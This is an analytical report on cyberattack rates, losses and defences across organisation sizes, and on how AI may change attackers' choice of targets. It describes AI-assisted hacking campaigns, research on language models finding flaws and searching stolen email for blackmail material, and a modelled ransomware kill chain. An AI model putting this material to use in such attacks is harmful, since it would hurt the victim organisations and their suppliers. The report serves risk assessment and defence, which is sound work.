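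Hospitals depend on suppliers, so an attack on a supplier can disrupt care even if the hospital's own defences are strong. When criminals attacked a company that ran pathology services in south-east London in 2024, two hospital trusts had to postpone thousands of appointments and operations. A test against a well-defended hospital network would have missed that route. The National Audit Office found that the UK government did not have enough oversight of cyber resilience in the wider public sector, which includes National Health Service hospitals.

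In these sectors, the gap between large and small operators could matter more than the average level of defence. In a hypothetical country with 1,000 water utilities, suppose the 50 largest serve 80% of the population. If 90% of the large utilities and 10% of the small ones have a security team on duty day and night, then only 14% of all utilities have such a team, but they serve about 74% of the population. An undefended test network would therefore represent most utilities but only a minority of their customers.

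An assessor should not assume that larger operators are better defended. A large utility can afford specialists, but it may also have many sites, old control equipment and divisions that run their own IT. The business survey and the federal ratings give conflicting evidence on the effect of size, so an assessor needs data from the sector in question, broken down by operator size.

### What the labels tell an assessor

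A federal body in a rich country probably collects logs, has a written incident plan and can get help from a national agency. It may still have unpatched systems and unfilled security jobs, and it may have no one watching for alerts overnight. On this evidence, an assessor can't put a government target in the staffed tier without asking who is on duty.

"Critical infrastructure" is even less informative about defence, because it describes what society would lose if the target failed. OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to "hardened real-world critical systems", but "hardened" and "critical" need separate evidence, since a system such as a town's water controls can be critical without being hardened.

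A useful description of defences covers one system and the people who run it. Some divisions of the Federal Reserve Board keep their own IT, so even "central bank" covers networks with different managers. An assessor could describe one target as "a tax agency's payment system, with critical flaws left unfixed for more than 30 days, an independently reviewed response team and analysts on duty at all hours". Another might be "a water utility with 12 employees, multi-factor login for remote access to its pumps, and a contractor who reads the alerts on weekdays". If the description includes a maturity rating, it should give the year and version of the standard, and whether anyone outside the organisation checked the result.

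## Which organisations are attacked, and where does the damage fall?

Large organisations report cyber attacks more often than small ones do, but most victims are still small firms because there are so many of them. Most incidents cost little or nothing, while a few very expensive ones, mostly at large organisations or at suppliers that many others rely on, can account for most of the total losses. A test network modelled on the typical victim may therefore differ greatly from the networks where most of the damage occurs.

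### Attack rates by size

DSIT and the Home Office asked the businesses in the UK survey about attacks as well as defences. Overall, 43% had noticed a breach or attack in the previous 12 months, and 19% had been victims of a cyber crime. The last column of the table combines the crime rates with the share of businesses in each size class.

| Business size | Share of businesses | Noticed a breach or attack | Victim of a cyber crime | Share of all cyber crime victims (calculated) |
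|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 81% | 42% | 17% | 71% |
| Small | 16% | 46% | 24% | 20% |
| Medium | 3% | 65% | 41% | 6% |
| Large | 1% | 69% | 48% | 2% |

A large business is nearly three times as likely as a micro business to report a cyber crime, but about nine in ten victims have fewer than 50 employees.

Both rates are a poor guide to how often attackers break in. The "breach or attack" figure includes failed attempts, and about half of the affected businesses had experienced only phishing. The crime figure is also mostly phishing, which 93% of victims reported. Phishing counts as a crime if an employee engaged with the message, for example by opening an attachment, or if the sender targeted that specific recipient, so this figure also includes some failed attempts.

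Without phishing, the crime rate falls to 3% of businesses, or about 38,000 firms. The remaining crimes are hacking, ransomware, other malware and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a website. They are the closest match to what assessors simulate on cyber ranges. Among large businesses the rate was 6%, down from 15% a year earlier. That was about twice the rate for all businesses in the latest survey, and almost four times the rate in the one before. Neither ratio is reliable, because the sample had only 155 large businesses, and 6% of those is about nine firms.

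### The effect of better detection

A business can report only the attacks it notices. DSIT and Home Office suggest that the lower rates among micro and small businesses may partly reflect weaker monitoring. If attackers affected 69% of businesses of every size and large businesses always noticed, about 39% of affected micro businesses would have to miss every breach or attack for only 42% of micro businesses to report one. That is plausible, since about half of businesses report no security monitoring. Differences in detection alone could therefore explain the whole gap in reported breaches and attacks.

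The gap in cyber crime is harder to explain by missed detection, because about 65% of the affected micro businesses would have to miss every crime. This is still possible, since a large firm's email filter may log a targeted message that the owner of a small firm deletes without thinking about it.

Reports of ransomware depend less on a business's ability to detect attacks than reports of other attacks do, because criminals who want a ransom have to contact the victim. In the survey, 7% of large businesses and 3% of medium ones reported that ransomware had targeted their devices, compared with 1% overall. These figures include attempts that security software blocked, so detection still has some influence. Attackers probably do target large businesses more often, but we can't tell from the survey how much more often.

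Some of that extra risk comes from having more employees and more inboxes. On the headcounts assumed earlier, a large business has about 250 times as many employees as a micro business, yet it is less than three times as likely to report a cyber crime. A yes-or-no question also doesn't count repeat attacks. The median victim reported three cyber crimes in the year, while the mean was 19, so a minority of businesses suffered a great many.

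Among businesses that noticed an attack, large and small ones were equally likely to be harmed. About 19% of affected businesses reported a bad outcome, such as losing access to files or money. Large firms may face more determined attackers but have better defences, so the two effects cancel out. Or small firms might mainly notice the attacks that hurt them, which would raise their harm rate.

### What incident investigators find

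Companies that investigate break-ins can work from technical evidence instead of a manager's memory. But they see only the cases that reach them, and each company sees a different mix.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* combines data on more than 31,000 incidents from almost a hundred contributors, including investigators, law enforcement bodies and insurers. In the ransomware cases where Verizon knew the victim's size, about 96% of victims had fewer than 1,000 employees. According to Verizon, many of these attackers target organisations broadly and compromise those with a stolen password in circulation or an unpatched device at the edge of the network.

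Small organisations can make up 96% of Verizon's ransomware victims without attracting more than their share of attacks, because most organisations are small. Businesses with 250 or more employees are about 1% of UK employers, so those with 1,000 or more must be well under 1%. Organisations of that size make up 4% of Verizon's victims. If the victims come from a population similar to the UK's, these large organisations suffer at least four times their share of attacks.

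Small organisations also seem to enter Verizon's data mainly after a serious incident. Attackers are known to have taken data in 99% of the incidents at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, against about 71% overall. Verizon's contributors probably never hear about failed or minor attacks on small firms. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026), a companion report on insurance claims, calls the incident data "a sample of convenience".

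*Nowhere, man* (2026), from the security company Sophos, covers fewer cases in more detail. Of its 661 selected cases, 84% come from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. More than two-thirds involved customers of Sophos' managed detection service, in which an outside team monitors a client's systems. The sample is therefore useful for studying small organisations, but these organisations have unusually good monitoring.

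Among those customers, the median time from the start of an attack to its detection was two days, compared with five days in cases where an organisation called Sophos in to investigate. Monitoring probably explains some of the difference, but organisations that ask for an investigation may also face different attacks. Two days is still a long time for an intruder, since in the median case attackers made their first attempt on Active Directory, the system that controls accounts on most company networks, 3.4 hours after getting in.

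Sophos also reports that 88% of ransomware attacks reached the encryption stage outside business hours, which it defines as 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays. Those hours make up only 50 of the 168 in a week, so about 70% of attacks would reach encryption outside them if attackers had no preference. Attackers do favour nights and weekends, but less strongly than the 88% suggests. This preference hardly matters for an organisation in the monitored tier, because most attacks would reach encryption with nobody on duty either way.

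Sophos found that missing logs were the second most common shortcoming, after a lack of multi-factor login (59% of cases). Often there were no logs at all, and cases in which a system had deleted them too early doubled in a year. Some firewalls keep logs for only seven days by default, and a few for only 24 hours. In 42% of cases, investigators could tell that an attacker had used compromised credentials but not how the attacker got them. The organisations with the weakest monitoring therefore provide the least evidence about how attacks succeed.

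### Who notices first

According to the *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, the victim found the first evidence of an intrusion in 52% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations. An outside party, such as the police, notified the victim in 34%, and the attacker did so in 14%. In ransomware cases, the attacker notified the victim in 44% and the victim noticed first in 41%.

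If victims are surprised by a ransom note, nobody stopped the attack before it did its damage. For that attack, they were effectively in the unmonitored tier, even if they were paying for monitoring. The 41% isn't a count of successful defences either, because it could include cases where employees arrived at work to find their files locked.

The median time to detection in Mandiant's data was 14 days, up from 11 a year earlier and far longer than in Sophos's. The two companies see different intrusions, and Mandiant bases its figures on targeted attacks. In its espionage cases, the median was 122 days. One stealthy tool that Mandiant tracks stayed in place for an average of 393 days. Many organisations keep logs for 90 days, so by the time they find such an intruder, they can no longer tell how the intruder got in.

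Mandiant's client list also affects its industry figures. In *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the sectors Mandiant investigated most were high tech (17%) and finance (14.6%). Companies in those sectors can afford an expensive investigation and have reasons to commission one, whereas a twelve-person accountancy practice would probably restore its backups without an investigation.

| Source | Whose cases | Probable effect on the sample |
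|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Almost a hundred contributors, with a tilt towards North America | Small organisations appear mainly after a confirmed data theft |
| Sophos | Its own clients, most of them with outside monitoring | Small organisations with better defences than usual |
| Mandiant | Its own clients, after targeted attacks | More espionage and more well-funded victims |

All of these collections omit intrusions that nobody noticed and most attacks that a security team stopped early without outside help. An assessor therefore can't calculate a success rate for a defender tier by dividing one group's successes by its attempts.

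Sophos (2026) surveyed organisations that ransomware criminals had attacked. It found that 34% of those with 100 to 250 employees stopped the attack before encryption or extortion, compared with 46% of those with 3,001 to 5,000. More than half of the larger organisations therefore still failed to stop it, and the gap of 12 percentage points is modest compared with the differences in what an attack costs.

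### The typical loss and the average loss

DSIT and the Home Office asked affected businesses what their most disruptive breach or attack had cost them. The median answer was £0. Three-quarters put the cost at £200 or less, and 5% put it at £4,000 or more. Even among businesses that suffered harm, such as a loss of files, the median was £560.

Losses in US insurance claims start much higher, because a business with a small loss has no reason to claim. In about 25,000 claims with a loss above the policyholder's deductible, Verizon found a median of $83,000. One claim in ten exceeded $920,000, and one in forty exceeded $5 million.

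Verizon deliberately leaves out the average, but says it would be in the seven-figure range. That is enough to show how concentrated the losses are. An average of $1 million or more is higher than the $920,000 that marks the top tenth, so at least nine claims in ten are below average. The cheapest half of claims cost at most $83,000 each, and the next 40% cost at most $920,000 each. Together they can contribute no more than

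0.5 × $83,000 + 0.4 × $920,000 ≈ $410,000

to the average. The most expensive tenth must supply the rest, which is at least 59% of all losses. The true share is probably much higher, since few of the claims in the middle group will have been close to $920,000.

Large organisations make the largest insurance claims. The median claim was $38,000 for businesses with revenue under $25 million and $283,000 for those above $250 million. The most expensive 2.5% of claims started at about $1 million for the smaller businesses and $22 million for the larger ones. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the average US claim at the insurer Chubb from companies with at least $1 billion in revenue doubled to about $4.4 million in 2025, while claims from small and medium businesses stayed stable.

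The order reverses when losses are measured as a share of revenue. In the most expensive 2.5% of cases, small businesses lost more than 7% of a year's revenue, while larger businesses lost no more than 2%. Assessors will look mainly at large victims if they care about total economic damage, but may look at small ones if they care about businesses closing.

These figures leave out uninsured businesses and costs that policies don't cover, and they count losses only up to each policy's limit. Verizon describes them as a floor. The limits mainly affect the largest losses, so actual losses are probably even more lopsided than the claims.

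### One event against hundreds of thousands

In 2025 an attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production for weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades major incidents, estimated the cost to the UK economy at £1.9 billion. The same year the retailer Marks & Spencer told investors that an attack would reduce its operating profit by about £300 million, before insurance and savings. Lawsuits can add to the costs for years, and Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) notes that Jaguar Land Rover now faces numerous class actions.

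About 612,000 UK businesses noticed a breach or attack in the survey year. They would have had to lose about £3,100 each to match the estimated cost of the attack on Jaguar Land Rover, but 90% of them said their worst incident cost no more than about half that. The Jaguar Land Rover estimate is also more than twice what insurers paid on 5,500 cyber claims from 95 countries over 13 years, which the broker Willis put at about $1 billion in total (Insurance Journal, 2026).

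A random survey can hardly measure losses like these. The UK has a little over 8,000 large businesses and Ipsos interviewed 155 of them, so each had about a 2% chance of being included. In most years the survey would miss the worst-hit company, and the average would be far too low. If it did reach a company that had lost £1 billion, that company would represent about 53 large businesses and add about £53 billion to the estimated national loss. DSIT and the Home Office stopped publishing average costs this year, partly because of this sampling error and partly because an average dominated by one loss could reveal who had suffered it.

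The median avoids that problem because it doesn't depend on the size of the largest losses. It is the right figure for a business owner who wants to know what a typical incident costs, but it can't be used to estimate the national loss. The median is £0, so multiplying it by the number of victims would also give £0.

### Damage that starts at a supplier

The damage from an attack on one organisation may fall on another. Verizon's *Cybersecurity insights for SMBs* (2026) reports that 48% of breaches involve a third party, such as a supplier or software maker, a share that rose 60% in a year.

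In 2013 attackers got into the network of Target, a large American retailer, with login details they had stolen from a small supplier, a refrigeration contractor. Target later put its total costs at $292 million, of which insurers covered $90 million. A survey of the contractor's own losses would have missed almost all of the damage.

Damage can also spread when a supplier stops working. Suppose a payroll bureau with 12 employees serves 300 client firms. An attack costs the bureau £20,000 to put right, and each client loses £2,000 in staff time and late payments. The total is £620,000, about 97% of it outside the bureau. In a table of losses by size of victim, the bureau would look like any other small firm with a modest loss.

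Insurance claims confirm that incidents of this kind are expensive. Verizon found a median loss of about $141,000 per claim when criminals compromised a hosting or service provider and its customers were also affected. Incidents that began with faulty or malicious software from a supplier were only 2% of claims, but their median loss was about $253,000, three times the overall median. The largest losses passed $100 million and used up the whole policy, so the claims don't show their full cost. Verizon includes software bugs that caused major outages in this category, so some of these incidents were accidents rather than attacks.

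Harm also spreads from large companies to small ones. The Cyber Monitoring Centre counted more than 5,000 UK organisations affected by the Jaguar Land Rover attack, many of them suppliers that lost orders. Better security at those suppliers would not have helped them, because the attackers never touched their networks.

An assessor can't reliably infer the harm at stake from a firm's defences alone, because that harm also depends on who relies on the firm. Two small, unmonitored firms could have identical networks and give identical test results, even if one has few business connections and the other holds login details for a hundred larger companies. A cyber range doesn't include the companies that depend on each firm.

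### Why many weak targets escape

Plenty of organisations have poor defences and come to no serious harm in a given year. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, then at Microsoft Research, offered an explanation in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). They were writing about individual internet users, most of whom ignored security advice and got away with it. Their answer was that an attack on a large population has to pay on average. If *p* is the chance that an attack succeeds, *v* is what the attacker earns from a success and *c* is the cost of each attempt, an attack pays when

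*p* × *v* > *c*.

One of their examples is people who use a pet's name to protect an account. An attacker who learned the names could get into a few bank accounts, but learning them for a million people would cost more than those accounts were worth. The attacker can't tell in advance which accounts would be profitable, so even the valuable and badly protected ones aren't attacked.

The same reasoning applies to companies. A criminal who attacked 1,000 small companies, of which one in 50 would pay £20,000, would collect an average of £400 per company. If each attempt takes a day of skilled work worth £500, the attacks would lose money, so the criminal leaves all 1,000 companies alone, including the 20 that would have paid. If each attempt costs £50, attacking all of them becomes profitable, even though none of them has changed its defences.

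Verizon's ransomware figures show that small firms don't escape every kind of attack. Criminals have long been able to automate the early stages, such as scanning for vulnerable devices and trying stolen passwords. Some groups specialise in this work and pass the access they gain to others. Mandiant found that an earlier compromise was the most common way into ransomware victims, at 30% of cases, and that the median time before a second group had access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The cost of skilled labour has protected weak targets, because attackers still needed a skilled person for tasks such as exploring an unfamiliar network or working out what its owner would pay to keep private.

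### How language models could change the calculation

Nicholas Carlini and co-authors argued in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) that language models will reduce the effort needed to find software flaws and tailor attacks to individual victims. Attackers have tended to look for flaws in software with millions of users, because a hard search needs a large payoff. A model could find many easier flaws in products with only a few thousand users each. It could also read a victim's stolen files and look for whatever would hurt that victim most, whereas ordinary ransomware treats every victim the same way. The researchers tried this on the published emails of Enron, the failed energy company, and a model working without human help found sensitive personal information suitable for blackmail.

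They acknowledged that some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely. Costs have since fallen. In July 2026, AISI estimated that a full run with an open-weight model cost $46. That is close to the cheaper case in the example above, although the model didn't complete the attack.

However, cheaper attacks won't necessarily lead to many more attacks on small firms. The cost *c* also includes negotiating with victims, moving the money and avoiding arrest, and a model good at breaking into networks may not help much with those. The payoff *v* could also fall. In Verizon's data, 69% of ransomware victims didn't pay, and the median payment fell from $150,000 to $139,875 in a year.

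How attackers will use the time they save is also uncertain. If a gang can handle only 20 victims a month, it will pick the 20 most profitable, and AI that makes large companies easier to attack could draw it away from small ones. If AI removes that limit, the gang can attack everyone who is worth more than the cost of an attempt. The limit protects weak and low-value targets, so they lose that protection only if AI removes it.

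Koch (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, expects small and mid-sized German and European firms to lose the protection of seeming too small for a tailored attack. He argues that automated campaigns can reach these firms anyway, and that many of them have no round-the-clock monitoring. His paper reviews existing evidence and adds no new measurements, so it doesn't show that this change has happened.

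The investigators' figures from 2025 don't show that AI has led attackers to choose smaller targets either. Kutscher wrote that Mandiant did not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and Sophos could verify only one use of generative AI by an attacker in its caseload, a faked video. AI use is hard to prove from the victim's side, and both sets of cases predate the much stronger models of 2026. Verizon reports that attackers use generative AI to help choose targets, but that isn't evidence that they now choose smaller ones.

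### Two AI-assisted campaigns

Reports on two campaigns in which AI did much of the hacking give some idea of how attackers choose their targets. One attacker attacked whatever was weakly protected, while the other appears to have chosen targets for their value.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, reported that a Russian-speaking attacker used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. These devices control traffic into a network. The campaign ran from 11 January to 18 February 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026), a rate of about 16 devices a day. The attacker was probably one person or a small group. Security Boulevard's *Attacker Breached 600 FortiGate Appliances in AI-Assisted Campaign* (2026) quotes Amazon's view that an operation of this scale would once have needed a much larger and more skilled team.

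The attacker showed little interest in any particular country or industry. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the only apparent common factor was a FortiGate firewall reachable from the internet. Amazon did not see the attacker exploit any software flaws. The compromised devices had exposed management ports and weak passwords with no second login factor, so ordinary preventive controls would have kept the attacker out.

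Amazon says the attacker moved on to softer targets when they met "hardened environments or more sophisticated defensive measures". It doesn't define "hardened", which could mean little more than multi-factor login and a closed management port, given how the attacker got into the other targets. Moving on also doesn't show that the attacker tried seriously and failed, because with so many weak devices available, even an attacker who could have beaten a better defence had no reason to spend time on it.

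The count of 600 devices doesn't measure how many organisations were seriously harmed, because a compromised firewall gives an attacker only initial access. Amazon reports that the attacker then compromised the central account systems of "multiple" organisations and targeted their backups, which often precedes ransomware. Amazon doesn't say how large those organisations were or whether anyone was monitoring them.

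*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a very different choice of targets. A group that Anthropic believes is sponsored by the Chinese state used the company's Claude model to target about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Human operators picked the targets, and the group got into a small number of them.

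Many of those organisations probably had security staff, but Anthropic didn't describe their defences or say which kinds of organisation were breached. An intruder may get in through one neglected system at an otherwise well-run company, so the successes don't prove that the AI beat a staffed defender. Some attacks may have failed because Anthropic was banning the group's accounts as it discovered them, rather than because the defences worked.

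The attackers' targets fit what they wanted. Criminals can take money from almost anyone, so they have good reason to choose victims with weak defences. A spy who wants a chemical company's secrets can't get them from an accountancy practice, however weak its defences are. If AI lowers costs for both, criminals will probably attack more organisations in the unmonitored tier, while spies may attack more that have security staff.

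Neither account gives enough data to calculate a success rate. Amazon counted the devices that were compromised but not the ones the attacker tried, and Anthropic gave the approximate number of targets but only vaguely described how many were compromised. Even with both numbers, an assessor would need to know who was monitoring each network at the time to calculate a success rate for each defender tier.

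## How has a published risk model handled small and large targets?

SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, modelled attacks on small and large targets separately and estimated how AI would change each. It estimated that AI would increase ransomware mainly against small firms. It found no clear sign of target uplift, which is AI's effect in helping attackers take on larger or better-defended victims than before. The evidence is thin because human experts estimated AI's effect only for small firms, and the large firms in the model differ from the small ones in much more than their defences.

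### Four factors multiplied together

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, model nine scenarios, each with its own attacker, target and method. In the simplest, an amateur diverts invoice payments, and in the most advanced, a state's best hackers steal designs from a weapons manufacturer. The expected damage per year in each scenario is

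number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The researchers first estimated these factors assuming attackers get no real help from AI, using crime statistics, industry surveys and past cases. Nobody has measured how each factor would change as AI improved, so they asked experts to estimate this from benchmark scores.

The researchers used two benchmarks. Cybench is a set of capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench uses real flaws from programmes that pay outsiders to report them. They tied each factor to one of the two, for example linking the chance of getting into a network to BountyBench and the chance of spreading through it to Cybench. They admit that some factors, such as ransom negotiation, fit neither benchmark well.

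The experts estimated quantities such as how many gangs would attempt the attack, or how often a given step would work, if an AI could solve a particular task and every easier one. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and gave a second set. The researchers turned the answers into probability distributions and sampled from them repeatedly to get a range of possible losses. They did this for the best AI of autumn 2025 and for a hypothetical "saturated" level, at which an AI can solve even the hardest tasks they had selected.

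*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) relies on experts because historical data are scarce. That scarcity also makes it hard to check whether the experts are right.

### The small-business ransomware scenario

The victim in this scenario has 75 to 250 employees and annual revenue of $10 million to $50 million. Its defences meet C2M2 level 1 in every domain and level 2 in some, but these levels don't guarantee that anyone reads its alerts regularly. The attacker is a gang of about ten people. It breaks in through a flaw in internet-facing software, steals data, encrypts the firm's files and demands a ransom.

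Murray and colleagues estimate that about 10 gangs carry out this attack. They started from 700 ransomware affiliates, who attack victims with software supplied by larger criminal groups. They assumed that 200 of these were skilled ten-person gangs, that 80 of those went after firms of this size, and that 32 of the 80 both stole and encrypted data. About 29% of ransomware attacks begin by exploiting a software flaw, which leaves roughly 10 gangs. Several of these fractions are guesses, and the researchers give a range of 1 to 40.

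Each gang makes about 200 attempts a year. An attempt must succeed at eleven steps. The researchers treat two preparatory steps as certain to succeed, and the table gives their most likely values for the other nine. The simulated experts discussed below supplied the AI estimates. A dash means the researchers did not ask for a new estimate because the step already worked at least 85% of the time.

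| Step | Without AI | With 2025 AI | With saturated AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Run malicious software | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Find valuable systems and data | 85% | – | – |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Gather the data | 90% | – | – |
| Keep control from outside | 90% | – | – |
| Send the data out | 85% | – | – |
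| Encrypt files and disable recovery | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| All nine steps (calculated) | 6.4% | 10% | 13% |

Without AI, the chance of completing the attack is

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.064.

About one attempt in 16 ends with the firm's data stolen and its files encrypted. This is the success rate after an internet scan has shown the gang that the firm has a vulnerable system, not the rate for small firms picked at random. About 30% of victims pay, so 1.9% of attempts earn a ransom. An attacker who starts with a foothold, as on AISI's ranges, skips the first step and would steal the data and encrypt the files about 11% of the time.

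Ten gangs making 200 attempts each would complete about 128 attacks a year. Each completed attack would cost the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery, so total damage in the scenario would be about $102 million a year.

Multiplying the most likely values in the same way for the other two columns, with the estimated rises in gangs and attempts, raises the number of completed attacks to about 270 with 2025 AI and 590 with saturated AI. These estimates are very uncertain. With 2025 AI, even excluding the top and bottom 5% of results, the simulated chance of success ranges from 0.4% to 15% and the annual damage from $9 million to $1.7 billion.

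### How far to trust the 6.4%

The researchers checked their baseline by scaling up the gangs' ransom income to cover all affiliates. They got about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million that the analysis firm Chainalysis reported for 2024. This supports the overall scale of the estimate but not the chance of success, because gangs that made twice as many attempts and succeeded half as often would have the same income. Defences mainly affect the chance of success, so it is the number an assessor of defences needs most.

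The number of attempts also partly depends on an assumed success rate. The figure of 200 is a compromise between 150, which the researchers estimate a gang can manage, and two higher figures, 350 and 400. They calculated the higher figures by dividing the number of successes that gangs seem to achieve or need by an assumed success rate of about 10%. At a rate of 6.4%, those figures would be about 550 and 625.

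Past cases don't settle how many successful attacks to expect from a gang each year. LockBit, once the most active ransomware operation, had more than 2,500 victims in four years and about 190 affiliates, or roughly three victims per affiliate each year. At that rate, a ten-person gang would be expected to succeed more than 30 times a year if an affiliate is one person, but only about three times if an affiliate is a whole gang. The model uses both meanings in different parts of its calculation and gives about 13.

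### Small and large targets compared

The researchers built two pairs of scenarios to look for target uplift. In each pair, the same type of attacker uses broadly the same method against a smaller and a larger target. One pair covers ransomware, and the other covers state hackers who cut off electricity.

| Target | Size | Assumed defences | Change as AI improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm | 75–250 employees, revenue $10–50 million | C2M2 level 1, some level 2 | More gangs, and many more successful attacks |
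| Large firm | Hundreds to a few thousand employees, revenue $250 million–1 billion | C2M2 level 2, some level 3 | Little change in gangs, and a modest rise in successful attacks |
| Smaller electricity utility | About 500,000 customers, revenue $1–2 billion | RAND level 3 or just below | Larger rise in successful attacks than at the bigger utility |
| Larger electricity utility | 7–9 million customers, revenue $20–25 billion | Between RAND levels 3 and 4 | More attackers relative to the smaller utility, but a smaller rise in successful attacks |

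Murray and colleagues conclude that their ransomware results give no clear indication of target uplift, in which AI helps gangs move up to bigger victims. Such uplift should have noticeably increased the number of gangs attacking large firms, but that number hardly grew.

The electricity results are mixed. As AI approaches the saturated level, more state hackers try to attack the larger utility, which might be a form of target uplift. But successful attacks increase more at the smaller one. The researchers say they need to model the effect more directly.

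The "small" utility in this pair has more revenue than the "large" firm in the ransomware pair, so the result is weak evidence about a town's water company with a dozen employees. The two pairs also use different scales to measure defence. The research organisation RAND wrote its levels for protecting AI models from theft, and they don't convert into C2M2 levels.

### What the pairs can't separate

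The two firms in the ransomware pair differ in defences, but also in headcount, revenue and the ransom a gang can hope for, which is about $100,000 from the small firm and $1 million from the large one. If attacks on the large firm grow more slowly, the reason may be its better defences or its size. Separating these effects would require modelling a small firm with strong defences or a large firm with weak ones.

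It has neither, because the researchers base the level of defence on the type of target. This is a reasonable way to limit the number of scenarios, but it leaves out firms like the accountancy practice with a hired night watch. C2M2 level 2 doesn't guarantee night cover, so the two ransomware scenarios don't clearly compare an unmonitored firm with a staffed one.

The model also can't show gangs changing targets. Each scenario has its own count of gangs, so a rise in one count doesn't reduce the other, whereas a real gang that moved up to large firms would have less time for small ones. Experts in the workshop on small firms discussed how such a move might happen. Ransomware operators buy access to networks and give the better-defended ones to their more skilled affiliates. If AI made the weaker affiliates more skilled, operators might start giving them harder targets too.

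The model leaves out the most dramatic kind of target uplift because the researchers excluded combinations they considered unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. They acknowledge that if nobody carries out an attack today, the baseline numbers of attackers and attempts are zero, and multiplying them by any amount of AI assistance still gives zero. They would have to estimate the new numbers from scratch, which they call a different modelling challenge.

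### Human and simulated experts

The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate AI's effect, and nine accepted. Each had to make 50 estimates per round for the small-business scenario alone. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds, such as a malware analyst and a network defence specialist. One human expert then looked through the simulated estimates for implausible values.

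The researchers also ran the simulated experts on the small-business scenario to compare them with the human experts. The two groups' estimates of the chance that a step succeeds differed by no more than 6% on average. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower than the humans'. The human experts expected a much larger rise in total damage, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

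This matters for target uplift because one of its two measures, the number of gangs attacking large firms, is a quantity. If the simulated experts were similarly overcautious about large firms, they could have missed a real increase.

The simulated experts' estimates also had an odd implication for large firms, where expected ransomware damage fell when attackers got 2025 AI. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled gangs and slow them down, which is possible. But they also gave narrower and more even ranges than the baseline, which cut off the rare, very high values and lowered the average. The researchers acknowledge both causes. Part of the contrast between small and large firms may therefore come from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty.

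The researchers say that few people know both AI and cybersecurity well enough to do this work, and that the comparison with humans was tentatively promising but needs more validation. This defence seems fair for the chances of success but is harder to accept for the number of gangs.

### Defenders who stay the same

In the model, no target improves its security in response to AI. The researchers say they left this out because attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders, and that they could add it later. Their reason is stronger for a small firm with no security staff than for a large one whose security team may already use AI. If large firms adapt faster, attacks on them would grow even more slowly than the model predicts, so this omission is unlikely to have hidden target uplift.

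A bigger problem for assessors is that the model has no separate factor for detection. The researchers included the effect of evading defences in the other steps to avoid counting it twice. For example, the 50% chance of running malicious software partly reflects their view that about half of companies have advanced detection tools, but that small firms often lack the staff to respond before a fast attacker finishes. An assessor who wanted to add a night team would therefore have to re-estimate several steps. As an illustration, if the team cut the chances of running malicious software, gaining administrator rights, finding data and spreading by a fifth each, the 6.4% would fall to 2.6%. Nobody has measured the actual reduction.

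The 6.4% may also be too high for the firm described. The researchers assume that the firm generally gets the basics right, but in their reasons for individual steps they often describe typical small firms, which patch slowly and do little to separate parts of the network. They cite a figure of 34% for multi-factor login at medium-sized companies.

### Benchmarks that models have outgrown

When the researchers ran their risk model, the best AI they considered solved about 55% of the Cybench tasks it attempted. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) put the best score at about 93% in July 2026 and rejected the benchmark as saturated. On Cybench at least, current AIs are therefore closer to the risk model's hypothetical level than to its "2025 AI", and the risk model cannot represent anything stronger than that hypothetical level. Its BountyBench score was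 already out of date in 2025, because the public results didn't include newer AIs.

Murray and colleagues defend benchmarks as a way for experts to estimate the effects of AI that doesn't exist yet. But the estimates go no further than the hardest task selected, and some of what newer AI models can do falls outside the small-business scenario. The gangs in that scenario mostly exploit known flaws that firms have failed to patch. An AI that finds new flaws could let attackers into well-patched firms, but hardly any of the risk model's 2,000 attempts target such firms.

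The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but they think the results can still help with relative questions, such as which risks to deal with first. Comparing small and large firms is one such question, but the comparison depends heavily on the least reliable estimates in the study. An assessor can reasonably use the model to see which factors to ask about, but not as evidence that large firms are safe from gangs with AI.

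### Other models

Anterola and colleagues use a similar formula but sort attacks by attacker skill rather than defender strength. They also reuse SaferAI's small-business probabilities as a placeholder for a different attack, the takeover of a whole network, so any error in those numbers carries over. They describe all their parameter values as illustrative.

The researchers replace Cybench with The Last Ones, AISI's undefended range, as their main measure of AI capability. Claude Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, so they use a success rate of 60%, which doesn't account for the chance that someone would notice the attack. They caution that performance on the range isn't a direct estimate of how often real crimes succeed.

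The paper proposes that developers add safeguards once a model's completion rate on this range is distinguishable from zero, meaning that the lower end of a confidence interval is above zero. This requirement is meant to keep one lucky run from triggering safeguards, but with the type of interval used in the paper, a single success is enough to meet it.

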